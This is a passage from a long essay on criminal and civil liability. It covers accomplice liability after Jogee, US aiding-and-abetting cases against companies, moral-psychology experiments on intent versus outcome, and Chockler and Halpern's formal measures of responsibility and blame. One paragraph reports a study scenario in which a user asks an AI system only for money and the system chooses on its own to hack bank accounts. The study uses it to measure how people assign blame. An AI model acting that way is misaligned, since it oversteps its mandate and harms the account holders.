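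The requirement of intention protects people who were merely present less than its defenders usually claim, because jurors may infer both encouragement and intention from the same facts. If a teenager and his friends run towards a fight, his presence may be the main evidence both that he encouraged them and that he meant to. Hughes and Toulson stressed that the common law does not recognise guilt by association. Also requiring significant help would be a useful second check against convicting people on that basis. The gun supplier and the lookout would still be guilty, although jurors might disagree about how much help is significant.

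### Convictions after Jogee

Ormerod and Laird report in *Jogee loose ends* that most comment on *Jogee* was favourable. The legal magazine *Counsel* reported that almost 500 people were thought to have been convicted of murder as secondary parties between 2005 and 2013. The Supreme Court did not reopen all of these cases. Someone convicted under the old rule who has missed the deadline to appeal must show that letting the conviction stand would cause substantial injustice.

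This test gives weight to the finality of trials. Many of these people would have been convicted anyway, since jurors who were sure of the defendants' foresight might well have found intention too. But the test can leave one man serving life for murder while another who did the same thing a year later is guilty only of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal rejected a first group of challenges in October 2016. In 2018 it quashed the murder conviction of John Crilly, who had taken part in a burglary during which his accomplice punched and killed the elderly householder. Crilly pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

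Jogee had a retrial in September 2016, because the Supreme Court thought there was enough evidence for a jury to find that he intended serious harm. The second jury acquitted him of murder but convicted him of manslaughter, and he was sentenced to 12 years in prison. His case shows that the new test can change a verdict, but it may not do so often. In 2022, the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a charity, compared figures from before and after the ruling and found no clear fall in joint enterprise convictions.

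The Law Commission's 2026 proposal to divide murder into two degrees would make the accomplice's intention matter more. Under the principles in *Jogee*, an accomplice would be guilty of first-degree murder only if he intended to help someone who was acting with intent to kill. Jurors would have to decide whether a youth who shouted "Get him" meant to encourage a killing or a serious beating, though the youth himself may not have known which he meant.

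### Knowing what customers are doing

American courts have considered a similar question in civil claims against companies whose customers broke the law. To be liable for aiding and abetting a federal crime, a person must take an active step to further it and intend to make it easier to commit. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1938 that the person must participate in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

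A seller can meet this test. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy supplied a small-town doctor who was dealing in morphine. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine a year. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, even after the authorities warned it that criminal doctors were using it as a supplier. The Supreme Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it both knew about his dealing and promoted it.

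*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, for which the terrorist group ISIS claimed responsibility. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for aiding terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They said the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023) explains that the statute requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing.

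Knowing that ISIS used the platforms was therefore not enough to make the companies liable, because they had treated its supporters like their billions of other users and had no special duty to remove them. The Court still considered knowledge relevant. Tomaszewski, writing for the Charity & Security Network, notes that courts consider knowledge and assistance together, so a person who gives less help must have a guiltier state of mind to be liable.

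Two years later, the Court applied the same principles to gun manufacturers. Mexico had sued seven American companies, alleging that they supplied dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most claims over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had knowingly broken the law themselves, not just that they had been negligent. It argued that they had done so by aiding the dealers' crimes.

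In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Kagan (2025), writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that some gun dealers broke the law and that the manufacturers knew this, but held that this amounted to indifference rather than assistance. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the guilty dealers or shown that the manufacturers could. Mexico also complained about pistols with names like "El Jefe", but these might appeal to law-abiding buyers as well as cartels. Kagan doubted that selling to known rogue dealers on the same terms as everyone else would be enough either. Because the claim failed on this ground, the Court did not have to decide whether the manufacturers had proximately caused the violence in Mexico.

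English criminal law is harder on a seller who knows about a particular crime. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load of coal was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the offence, although the operator had nothing to gain from it. Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer will use it for murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the money, which is similar to the rule for the aircraft bomber.

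The argument for a stricter test in the American cases is that the companies sold a lawful product to large numbers of people. Almost any such company knows that a few customers will misuse its product, and if that knowledge were enough for liability, a telephone company would be an accomplice to every fraud committed by phone. The argument is weaker when a company knows which customers are misusing the product and could stop serving them.

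*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) was closer to that situation. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were sharing music illegally. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement. It had responded with warnings and suspensions, but the record companies thought it should have cut off repeat offenders. A jury found in 2019 that Cox had wilfully enabled the copying of more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, as Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeal court threw out the damages but upheld the finding that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

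On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A claimant can prove this intention only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Cox had discouraged infringement, and an internet connection has many lawful uses. Thomas wrote that "mere knowledge" of infringement is not enough (Mann, *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*).

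Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left open liability for aiding and abetting. Her approach is closer to *Jogee*, which lets jurors infer an intention to help from all the evidence, including what the defendant knew. Thomas's test is more predictable for companies. But it may let a provider escape liability even if it ignores every notice because infringers pay their bills, as long as it never encourages infringement and its service has substantial lawful uses.

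A person who intends to help with someone else's crime can be liable for it even if the help made no difference. Hirsi might have stabbed Fyfe even if Jogee had stayed silent, but Jogee would still have been guilty of murder if the second jury had been sure that he meant to help Hirsi cause serious injury. Foreseeing a crime is usually not enough for liability, even if the crime could not have happened without the help. Cox's subscribers, for example, could not have shared music over its network without the connection it sold them.

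## The poisoned coffee experiments: how people weigh belief against outcome

Jurors decide whether a driver meant to kill, or whether a youth who shouted "Get him" was encouraging a beating or a killing. Judges tend to assume that legal rules roughly match what ordinary people think about blame. Psychologists have tested this assumption by giving people short invented stories and changing one fact at a time.

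Liane Young, Fiery Cushman, Marc Hauser and Rebecca Saxe used the best-known of these stories in a brain-imaging study in 2007. A woman named Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker and spoons some white powder into the co-worker's coffee. The researchers varied what Grace believes about the powder and what happens to the co-worker, which gives four versions:

- Grace thinks the powder is sugar, and it is. The co-worker is fine.
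- Grace thinks it is poison, but it is sugar. The co-worker is fine.
- Grace thinks it is sugar, but it is poison. The co-worker dies.
- Grace thinks it is poison, and it is. The co-worker dies.

The belief that an act will cause harm and the harm itself usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one people are responding to. The second and third versions separate them. Young (2011) reports in *How We Read People's Moral Minds* that most participants thought Grace had done something seriously wrong when she believed the powder was poison, even though the coffee was harmless. When she killed her co-worker by mistake, most were inclined to excuse her. Young and Waytz (2013) write that people in such studies almost universally judge the failed poisoning to be morally worse than the fatal accident. These people would presumably agree with the House of Lords about Shivpuri, whose packages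 turned out to contain snuff.

Participants still blamed Grace more for the accident than for serving real sugar, although her intentions were the same in both cases. Moral luck could explain this, but so could her belief, which was false only in the accident. Young, Shaun Nichols and Saxe (2010) therefore added "extra lucky" characters, who also hold a false belief but happen to cause no harm. In one story, a father wrongly believes that his small son will stay out of the bath while he is away, and returns to find the boy sitting in it unharmed. Participants judged the extra lucky characters more like those whose false beliefs had led to harm than like those whose beliefs were true. They seemed to think that false beliefs were often somewhat careless.

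Nobes and colleagues (2023) argue that people who blame someone for an accident are mostly reacting to negligence. For example, people condemn a driver who was using a phone but forgive one who took every precaution. If so, some of the apparent effect of outcomes comes from judgements about fault. A reader who learns that Grace's co-worker died may wonder why Grace didn't check the container.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

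The answer also depends on what the researchers ask. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) varied belief, desire and outcome separately. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while a partner holds the metal. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it, and whether it does. Cushman wrote eight stories, each in eight versions. In the first three experiments, 1,120 people recruited through a website and split evenly among seven conditions each answered one of four questions on a seven-point scale.

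These figures are the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained in the first two experiments. Interactions and error accounted for the rest.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected how wrong people thought an act was, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. These figures describe average ratings for each version of a story, and would be smaller for individual answers because people disagree with one another.

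Belief mattered more than desire on every question. Readers judged Jenny more harshly when she expected to burn her partner but didn't want to than when she wanted to but didn't think she would. This supports Glanville Williams's view that someone who knows a harm is certain can't escape much blame by not wanting it. Cushman admits, however, that readers may have inferred a desire from the belief.

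The three factors also mostly added together in the judgements of Cushman's participants, instead of multiplying. Participants blamed people for failed attempts, which they would not have done if they had multiplied fault by the harm done, and slightly blamed people for harms they had neither wanted nor expected. Adding fault and harm is hard to defend as a principle of criminal law, because it assigns some blame to a driver who caused harm without being at fault.

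### When the harm happens anyway

In Cushman's third experiment, the harm always occurred, but sometimes from another cause. In one version, Jenny's partner lets go of the hot metal in time but then picks up a different hot piece. People blamed Jenny much less for trying to burn her partner when this happened than when nobody was burned, but their judgements of how wrong she had been hardly changed.

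A fourth experiment used a story close to *R v White*, in which a man put cyanide in his mother's drink and she apparently died of something else. An athlete named Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly convinced that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version nothing happens, and in the other the rival dies of an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. Cushman asked 200 people about each version. When the rival survived, 19.5 per cent wanted no prison sentence for Brown, compared with 34.5 per cent when the rival died. In a second sample, of 100 people for each version, the figures were 16 and 45 per cent. Those who did want to punish Brown chose similar sentences in both versions.

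Cushman explains this by two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it; in the other, they start from an act and consider the state of mind behind it. When the rival dies, people following the first process identify the hazelnuts as the cause, and some never consider what Brown was trying to do. When nobody is hurt, there is no cause to look for, so they consider only his intention. Young children judge mainly by results, and Cushman suggests that adults keep this way of thinking and add the second process to it.

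The experiment used only one pair of stories. The printed text of one mistakenly says that Brown had the hazelnut allergy, which may have confused people if they saw the same wording. But if the effect is real, a judge has good reason to tell jurors that the cause of death is immaterial to a charge of attempted murder, as Mr Justice Darling did at White's trial.

Brain studies give the theory some support. Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about beliefs. Participants then became harsher about accidents and more lenient about failed attempts, though they still thought the attempts were worse than the accidents. Nine patients with damage to an area involved in emotion even judged failed attempts less wrong than accidents. These results show that people can become less sensitive to beliefs while still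 responding to outcomes. They do not prove that two separate processes exist, because a single process that weighs both kinds of information could go wrong in the same way.

Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery raised a more serious difficulty for Cushman's theory in 2019. When they showed the same people a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, the great majority judged the two equally blameworthy. Punishment still depended more on the outcome. Blame and punishment may therefore come from different processes, although Cushman's theory implies that they share one.

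### Knowing and reckless

Jurors applying the *Model Penal Code* may have to choose among four levels of culpability, not just separate accidents from deliberate acts. In "Sorting Guilty Minds" (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues tested whether people can do this. In one story, someone either leaves lumber on a trail to make cyclists crash or drops it there while carrying it to a building site. Participants could generally recognise purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the Code's definitions. But Giffin and Lombrozo, in *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, note that participants were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing knowing from reckless conduct, and punished the two similarly.

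That is a serious problem in a homicide case, because the line between knowing and reckless killing usually separates murder from manslaughter under the Code, and *Woollin* draws a similar line in England. Jurors might confuse knowledge with recklessness because the difference is one of degree and a story has to convey it in a phrase or two, in which case better instructions could fix the problem. Or they might understand the difference but think it unimportant, since both people saw the danger and went ahead, and better instructions wouldn't change that.

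In "The Language of Mens Rea" (2014), Matthew Ginther and several of the same researchers found that clearer wording helped, but that people still had difficulty distinguishing knowledge from recklessness. In six studies published in 2018, they asked about knowledge of a fact, such as whether a briefcase contained drugs. With little or no training, people applied the Code's categories largely as its drafters had assumed. However, many thought recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge. At least for facts of this kind, the trouble seems to be partly that people disagree with the law.

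In 2017, Iris Vilares and colleagues tested whether brain activity differs between being certain of a fact and running a risk. They scanned 40 people who were deciding whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint in an imaginary smuggling task. Sometimes the suitcase certainly held contraband, and sometimes it only might. A computer program identified the situation from the scans about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only when people learned about the contraband before they learned how likely a search was. The study suggests that being certain and running a risk are different states of mind, even if observers confuse them. Courts could not use the result, because people are not scanned while they commit crimes, and a difference in brain activity does not show that one state deserves more punishment.

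People seem to share the law's exception for regulatory offences, which Justice Jackson described in *Morissette*. Giffin and Lombrozo found in 2016 that participants judged an unintentional theft much less harshly than a deliberate one, but judged unintentional speeding about as harshly as deliberate speeding. They found the same for shooting a migratory bird, although they never told participants which offences were strict liability. A speed limit could easily have been set five miles an hour higher, so breaking it on purpose reveals little about whether the driver wants to hurt anyone. That explanation works less well for their example of sex with a 16-year-old who looked older, because that rule is meant to protect a particular person.

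### The chairman who did not care

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people's moral views affect what they call intentional. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and the harm follows. Of those who read this version, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference with a story about a lieutenant who knows that an order will move soldiers into or out of the line of fire. When the order moved them into it, 77 per cent said he had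 done so intentionally, compared with 30 per cent when it moved them out.

The chairman foresees the effect equally clearly in both versions and is equally indifferent to it. Knobe concluded that moral judgement is part of how people apply the concept of intentional action. Others think that blame distorts people's judgement of whether an act was intentional. An article in the magazine The Psychologist links Knobe's result to a 1992 finding by Mark Alicke. People were more likely to blame a speeding driver for an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for them. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested instead that people avoid saying "not intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse.

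Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo gave a more charitable explanation. They argued that someone who breaks a norm has ignored a reason that would have stopped most people, so breaking it is better evidence of his attitudes than keeping it would be. Knobe later described a businessman in Nazi Germany who pursues profit in a way that also breaks a racist law. Most people said he had broken the law intentionally, though they presumably did not blame him for it. This is a problem for the view that blame alone produces the effect, and it favours an explanation based on norms.

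The dispute matters in court because English judges usually leave "intention" undefined. In *Moloney*, Lord Bridge advised them to rely on the jury's good sense unless an explanation is really necessary. If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, jurors who treat a foreseen harm as intentional are drawing a reasonable inference about the defendant's attitudes. But if jurors first decide that the defendant is bad and then find the intention that would convict him, their reasoning is circular. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in a review of research on mental states and moral judgement, call reasoning from an outcome to a state of mind "backwards inference".

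Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley (2012) found that people can call a harm intended even when they understand the other categories of mental state. Participants learned that an injured worker would receive more money only if the employer had intended the harm, and they overwhelmingly said that the employer had. When the researchers later asked them to classify what the employer had known, most correctly chose knowledge, recklessness or negligence, depending on the version, so they had evidently stretched the word "intended" to help the worker.

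In Knobe's story the result would make little difference under *Woollin*, because the chairman knows that the harm will happen. It would matter more for an accomplice. A shopkeeper who foresees that a customer will use a knife in a fight, and doesn't care, has not necessarily intended to help with the fight, but jurors may be quick to say that he helped intentionally. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Fewer people say that harming the environment was the chairman's "intention" than say that he harmed it "intentionally", which is roughly the distinction Antony Duff drew. A judge who wants jurors to consider purpose should therefore avoid the word "intentionally" or define it.

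### Cause, foresight and fault as separate questions

Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed in 2014 that people judge blame in steps. They first ask whether someone caused the harm and then whether it was intentional. If it was, they consider the person's reasons, and if not, they ask whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. The last two questions resemble those H. L. A. Hart thought a court should ask about negligence.

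Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this model in an experiment with 199 American mock jurors, who judged civil cases in which an AI system had contributed to an accidental harm. The researchers first taught them to treat lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability as separate tests. Jurors then divided the fault between the victim, the system's user, the company that deployed it and the system itself. Although the law does not allow a machine to be at fault, 36 per cent blamed the system. When told to leave it out, they moved some of that blame to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases concerned, depending on how the researchers counted these shifts.

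Some of the jurors also learned a rule that changed the payment sharply at a certain level of fault, such as the old rule that victims who are even slightly careless recover nothing. Few changed their percentages enough to cross that level, and those who did gave reasons that mentioned neither the rule nor the money. This result is more reassuring than that of the experiment with the injured worker, but it means that asking jurors to explain a verdict may not reveal what influenced it.

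Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to rate cause, blame and foreseeability separately on a scale from 0 to 100. In one story, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. Participants thought that removing either the user or the AI would have made the losses about equally less likely. Yet they rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 against 62) and far more to blame (87 against 47). In another version, the user asks only for money and the system chooses to hack. The user's ratings fell to 51 for cause and 50 for blame, and the foreseeability rating fell from 81 to 42.

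People therefore use a narrower idea of cause than the but-for test, and they already take account of who chose the harmful act and who could have expected it. Courts do something similar when they decide legal cause. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, the supplier of the heroin had not caused the man's death because the man himself chose to inject it. Jurors may find it difficult to settle causation before considering fault, even if a judge tells them to.

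In negligence cases, by contrast, jurors are supposed to judge conduct by an objective standard. But Brown argues in *Demystifying Mindreading for the Law* that they cannot help inferring what the defendant knew or noticed, and that the foreseeability test brings in these inferences without giving jurors any guidance on them.

### Should the law follow public opinion?

Experiments are good evidence about whether legal rules work as intended. If jurors cannot separate knowledge from recklessness, a sentencing scheme that relies on the difference will treat similar defendants differently by chance. A legislature can then rewrite the definition or merge the categories. Paul Robinson and John Darley argued that people are more willing to obey and help a legal system whose judgements they share. That gives lawmakers a reason to find out what people think, though not to adopt every view they find.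 The reason is weaker where a popular view is prejudiced. In one study, participants who could punish a man for public nudity only if they found it harmful were more likely to find harm if they disliked his opinions.

People also don't share a single set of intuitions that the law could follow. Most participants in this research have been American, and many were students. Giffin and Lombrozo cite a comparison of eight small-scale societies in which most people judged harmful acts more severely when they were intended, but the size of the difference varied, and in some places there was none. According to Brown, older adults rely more on outcomes than younger adults do. Intent also matters more for some wrongs than for others. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) describes experiments from 2011 in which people judged poisoning a colleague much worse when it was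 deliberate than when it was accidental, but judged rinsing one's own mouth with urine only slightly worse when it was deliberate.

The stories also tell participants exactly what someone believed, whereas jurors have to infer this from disputed evidence. An experiment can show that people would excuse Grace if they were sure she thought the powder was sugar, but not how readily they would believe her if she said so at a murder trial.

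Even a stable and nearly universal judgement would not settle what the law ought to do. Most people would punish a careless driver who kills a child more than an equally careless driver who doesn't, and this still seems to be true when they compare the two directly. David Lewis already knew that people react this way, and he could not have learned from a larger survey whether they are right.

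## The firing squad: blame as expected responsibility

When Fiery Cushman's participants assigned blame, they considered both what a person had caused and what they had believed. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a separate number between 0 and 1 for each. The degree of responsibility measures how decisive an act was for an outcome, given all the facts, while the degree of blame measures how decisive the act was likely to be, given what the person believed beforehand.

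The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet and nine hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows who has the bullet. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But before firing, each man thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

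Both numbers rely on a definition of cause that Joseph Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl, another computer scientist.

### Two rocks and a bottle

The definition uses causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each variable depends on the others. In a standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, so Billy's hits nothing. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken it if she had not thrown.

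Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* models the story with five variables: whether each child throws, whether each rock hits the intact bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. The model takes the children's decisions to throw as given. The equations for the rest are:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

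To find out what would have happened otherwise, we set one variable by hand and recalculate the others. If Suzy does not throw, her rock does not hit, Billy's does, and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose again that Suzy does not throw, the bottle stays whole. Her throw counts as a cause because the shattering depends on it when we hold that fact fixed.

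The full definition has three requirements. The act and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the act must change the outcome under some setting of the other variables. And the cause must contain nothing unnecessary, so "Suzy threw and sneezed" does not qualify.

On its own, the second requirement would count too many things as causes. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw would count as a cause too. Halpern and Pearl therefore also require that, in the imagined setting, the act still produces the outcome when we restore any of the facts between the act and the outcome to what they actually were. Billy's throw fails this test because the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw and we restore the fact that Billy's rock did not hit.

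The definition has changed several times since 2001. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) explains that he and Pearl revised it in 2005 because of a counterexample, and he proposes a further change. In this newer version, we may hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies this version to Suzy and Billy.

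The answer also depends on the model. If the model has no variables for which rock hits, nothing in it distinguishes the two children, and both throws count as causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this to evidence in court. To show that one gunman's shot killed the victim, rather than another's, a lawyer needs a fact that would have been different if the other shot had been fatal, such as the side on which the bullet entered. Halpern thinks his definition is better for not choosing the model, because disagreements about causes are often disagreements about which model is right.

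However, two stories can have the same equations and still seem different. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to start the fire. The match seems to be a cause of the fire. Now suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but an assassin has decided not to poison it. The person survives, and either the antidote or the assassin's decision would have been enough to ensure that. The equations match those for the fire, yet hardly anyone would say that the antidote saved the person's life.

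To separate such cases, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock rank situations by how normal they are. An act then counts as a cause only if the imagined situation in which the outcome does not happen is at least as normal as the real one. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so we may not call the antidote a cause by imagining that the coffee was poisoned. Legal and moral rules can help to decide what is normal. This brings the formal definition closer to legal cause, but it also introduces the kind of moral judgement that the *Model Penal Code* allows for with its bracketed "just". Halpern admits that a modeller can make any claim about causation false by choosing a suitable ranking.

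### How decisive was the act?

Under this definition, an act either is a cause or is not. If a candidate wins an election by eleven votes to none, each of the eleven votes is a cause of the victory. If the candidate wins by six to five, each of the six is a cause too, but these voters seem to matter more. Chockler and Halpern capture the difference with a formula for any act that is a cause:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

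Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the act. If an act is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

In the six-five election, the candidate would have lost if any one supporter had voted the other way, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. In the eleven-nil election, five supporters would have to change their votes before any of the other six became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote were 1,001 to none, it would be 1/501.

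Suzy's degree of responsibility is harder to determine. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, her throw becomes decisive without any change to the facts, so her degree of responsibility is 1. But then we have to imagine Billy throwing at an intact bottle and missing, although he never misses. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to imagine that Billy did not throw, which is one change, so her degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) also gives her 1/2, but it still holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. It apparently reaches 1/2 because its formula counts facts held fixed as well as facts changed.

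Experiments suggest that people judge responsibility in a similar way. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado found in 2010 that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted better than rival models how people divided responsibility within a group. Halpern cites later work arguing that people also consider how many ways there are to make someone's contribution decisive.

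People's degrees of responsibility for an outcome do not have to add up to 1, so a degree is not a person's share of the outcome. When two children's rocks hit the bottle together, each child has a degree of 1/2 if either rock would have broken it, and 1 if it took both. The six decisive voters each have a degree of 1, for a total of 6.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead divides an outcome into shares using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds to every possible group of the others. This method would give each of the six voters 1/6 of the credit for the victory. That makes sense for dividing credit or costs, but a 1/6 share doesn't show that any one of the voters could have changed the result.

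Tort law often does not reduce a person's liability to match either kind of number. Suppose the bottle was worth $100 and the two rocks hit it together. Chockler and Halpern note that under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. The rule protects the victim, who should not lose money because there were two wrongdoers. A formula for shares would be more useful for deciding what the wrongdoers owe each other afterwards.

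### Averaging over what the agent believed

Someone who is about to act seldom knows all the facts. Chockler and Halpern describe the person's uncertainty by an epistemic state, which lists the situations that the person considers possible before acting and gives a probability for each. These situations can differ in their facts, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure, or in how the world works, such as whether a drug is dangerous. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across these situations, weighted by their probabilities:

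degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely. Billy may already have broken the bottle, in which case her degree of responsibility is 0. His rock may hit at the same moment as hers, which gives her 1/2. Her rock may arrive first, which gives her 1 if we are allowed to imagine Billy missing. Or Billy may not throw at all, which also gives her 1. Her degree of blame is the average, (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 5/8.

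For a marksman, the calculation is simpler. If he has the only live bullet, his degree of responsibility is 1, and if he has a blank it is 0, so his degree of blame equals the probability he gives to having the bullet. This table includes two marksmen who are certain but wrong:

| Marksman | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Has the bullet, thinks the chance is 1 in 10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Has a blank, thinks the chance is 1 in 10 | 0 | 1/10 |
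| Has the bullet, is sure he has a blank | 1 | 0 |
| Has a blank, is sure he has the bullet | 0 | 1 |

The marksman who is sure he has a blank resembles Grace in the experiments, when she thinks the poison is sugar and kills her co-worker. The marksman who is wrongly sure he has the bullet resembles Shivpuri, who thought he was carrying drugs. Averaging responsibility over the marksman's beliefs therefore gives a high degree of blame for a failed attempt.

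It also means that the degree of blame does not depend on what happened. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan would approve, since they think luck should not affect what people deserve. Those who would punish a murder more heavily than a failed attempt could use the degree of responsibility alongside the degree of blame, but Chockler and Halpern do not say how to combine the two.

### Ten live bullets

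Now suppose that all ten rifles hold live bullets, any of which would be enough to kill the prisoner, and that the marksmen know this. One man's shot would be decisive only if the other nine held their fire, so by the formula each man's degree of responsibility is 1/(9 + 1) = 1/10. Since none of them is uncertain about any of this, each man's degree of blame is also 1/10.

This is the same degree of blame as when there was one live bullet, and it would be the same for any number in between. If two of the rifles are loaded, a marksman has a 2 in 10 chance of firing a live bullet. If he does, his degree of responsibility is 1/2, because he shares the killing with one other man. His degree of blame is therefore 2/10 × 1/2 = 1/10. Each extra bullet makes him more likely to be a killer but also adds another killer to share the responsibility, and the two effects cancel.

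The degree of blame is thus the same for a marksman who runs a small risk of being the only killer and for one who is certain to be one killer among ten, although their positions are very different. If only one bullet is live, a marksman who refuses to fire reduces the prisoner's chance of dying by ten percentage points. If all ten are live, his refusal makes no difference to whether the prisoner dies, but he knows that he will be killing a man if he fires.

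If the execution were unlawful, a court would treat all ten men with live bullets as having caused the death, even though no single shot meets the but-for test, and could convict each man of the full offence of murder. If only one man had a live bullet, only he would have caused the death, and the prosecution would have to rely on accomplice liability or attempted murder to convict the others.

Reporting a second number alongside the degree of blame would avoid the problem. Halpern also calculates the probability that an act is a cause, without reducing it when there are other causes. For the marksmen, this probability is 1/10 with one live bullet and 1 with ten. A court that wanted to know how sure a man was that he would kill someone should use this number. The degree of blame would mislead the court, because a man could lower his own blame by recruiting more people to shoot.

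### What the doctor believed and should have known

Chockler and Halpern's most useful example for lawyers is a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure. The patient dies from it. The doctor did not know that the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, so the drug could not kill in any of the situations he considered possible. His degree of responsibility is 1, but given what he actually believed, his degree of blame is 0.

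A lawyer for the patient's family might argue that the medical literature described the danger and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. If he had, he would have thought the drug likely to kill. Relative to those beliefs, his degree of blame is high.

Both calculations use the same formula but different beliefs. Using the doctor's actual beliefs gives a subjective test, like the test of recklessness in *R v G*. Using the beliefs he should have had gives an objective test, like the test of negligence in *The Wagon Mound*. Chockler and Halpern think actual beliefs are relevant to intent, and Halpern adds that the beliefs someone should have had may be more appropriate for assessing liability. This division is too simple for criminal law, since recklessness also depends on actual beliefs, and some crimes require only negligence.

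There may also be more than one answer to what the doctor should have known. Suppose that one patient in five has high blood pressure and the drug kills half of those patients. If the doctor should have read the literature but did not have to test this patient, his degree of blame is 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10. If he should also have known from a test that this patient had high blood pressure, it is 1/2. Someone has to decide what he should have known before applying the formula.

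The English courts faced this choice in a real case. In February 2012 an optometrist, Honey Rose, gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test in Ipswich and recorded no concerns. Retinal photographs from the same visit showed a swollen optic nerve, for which any competent optometrist would have referred him urgently to hospital. Five months later he died from a build-up of fluid in his brain. The Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017) records that surgeons could have treated the condition until the day he died. A jury convicted Rose of gross negligence manslaughter.

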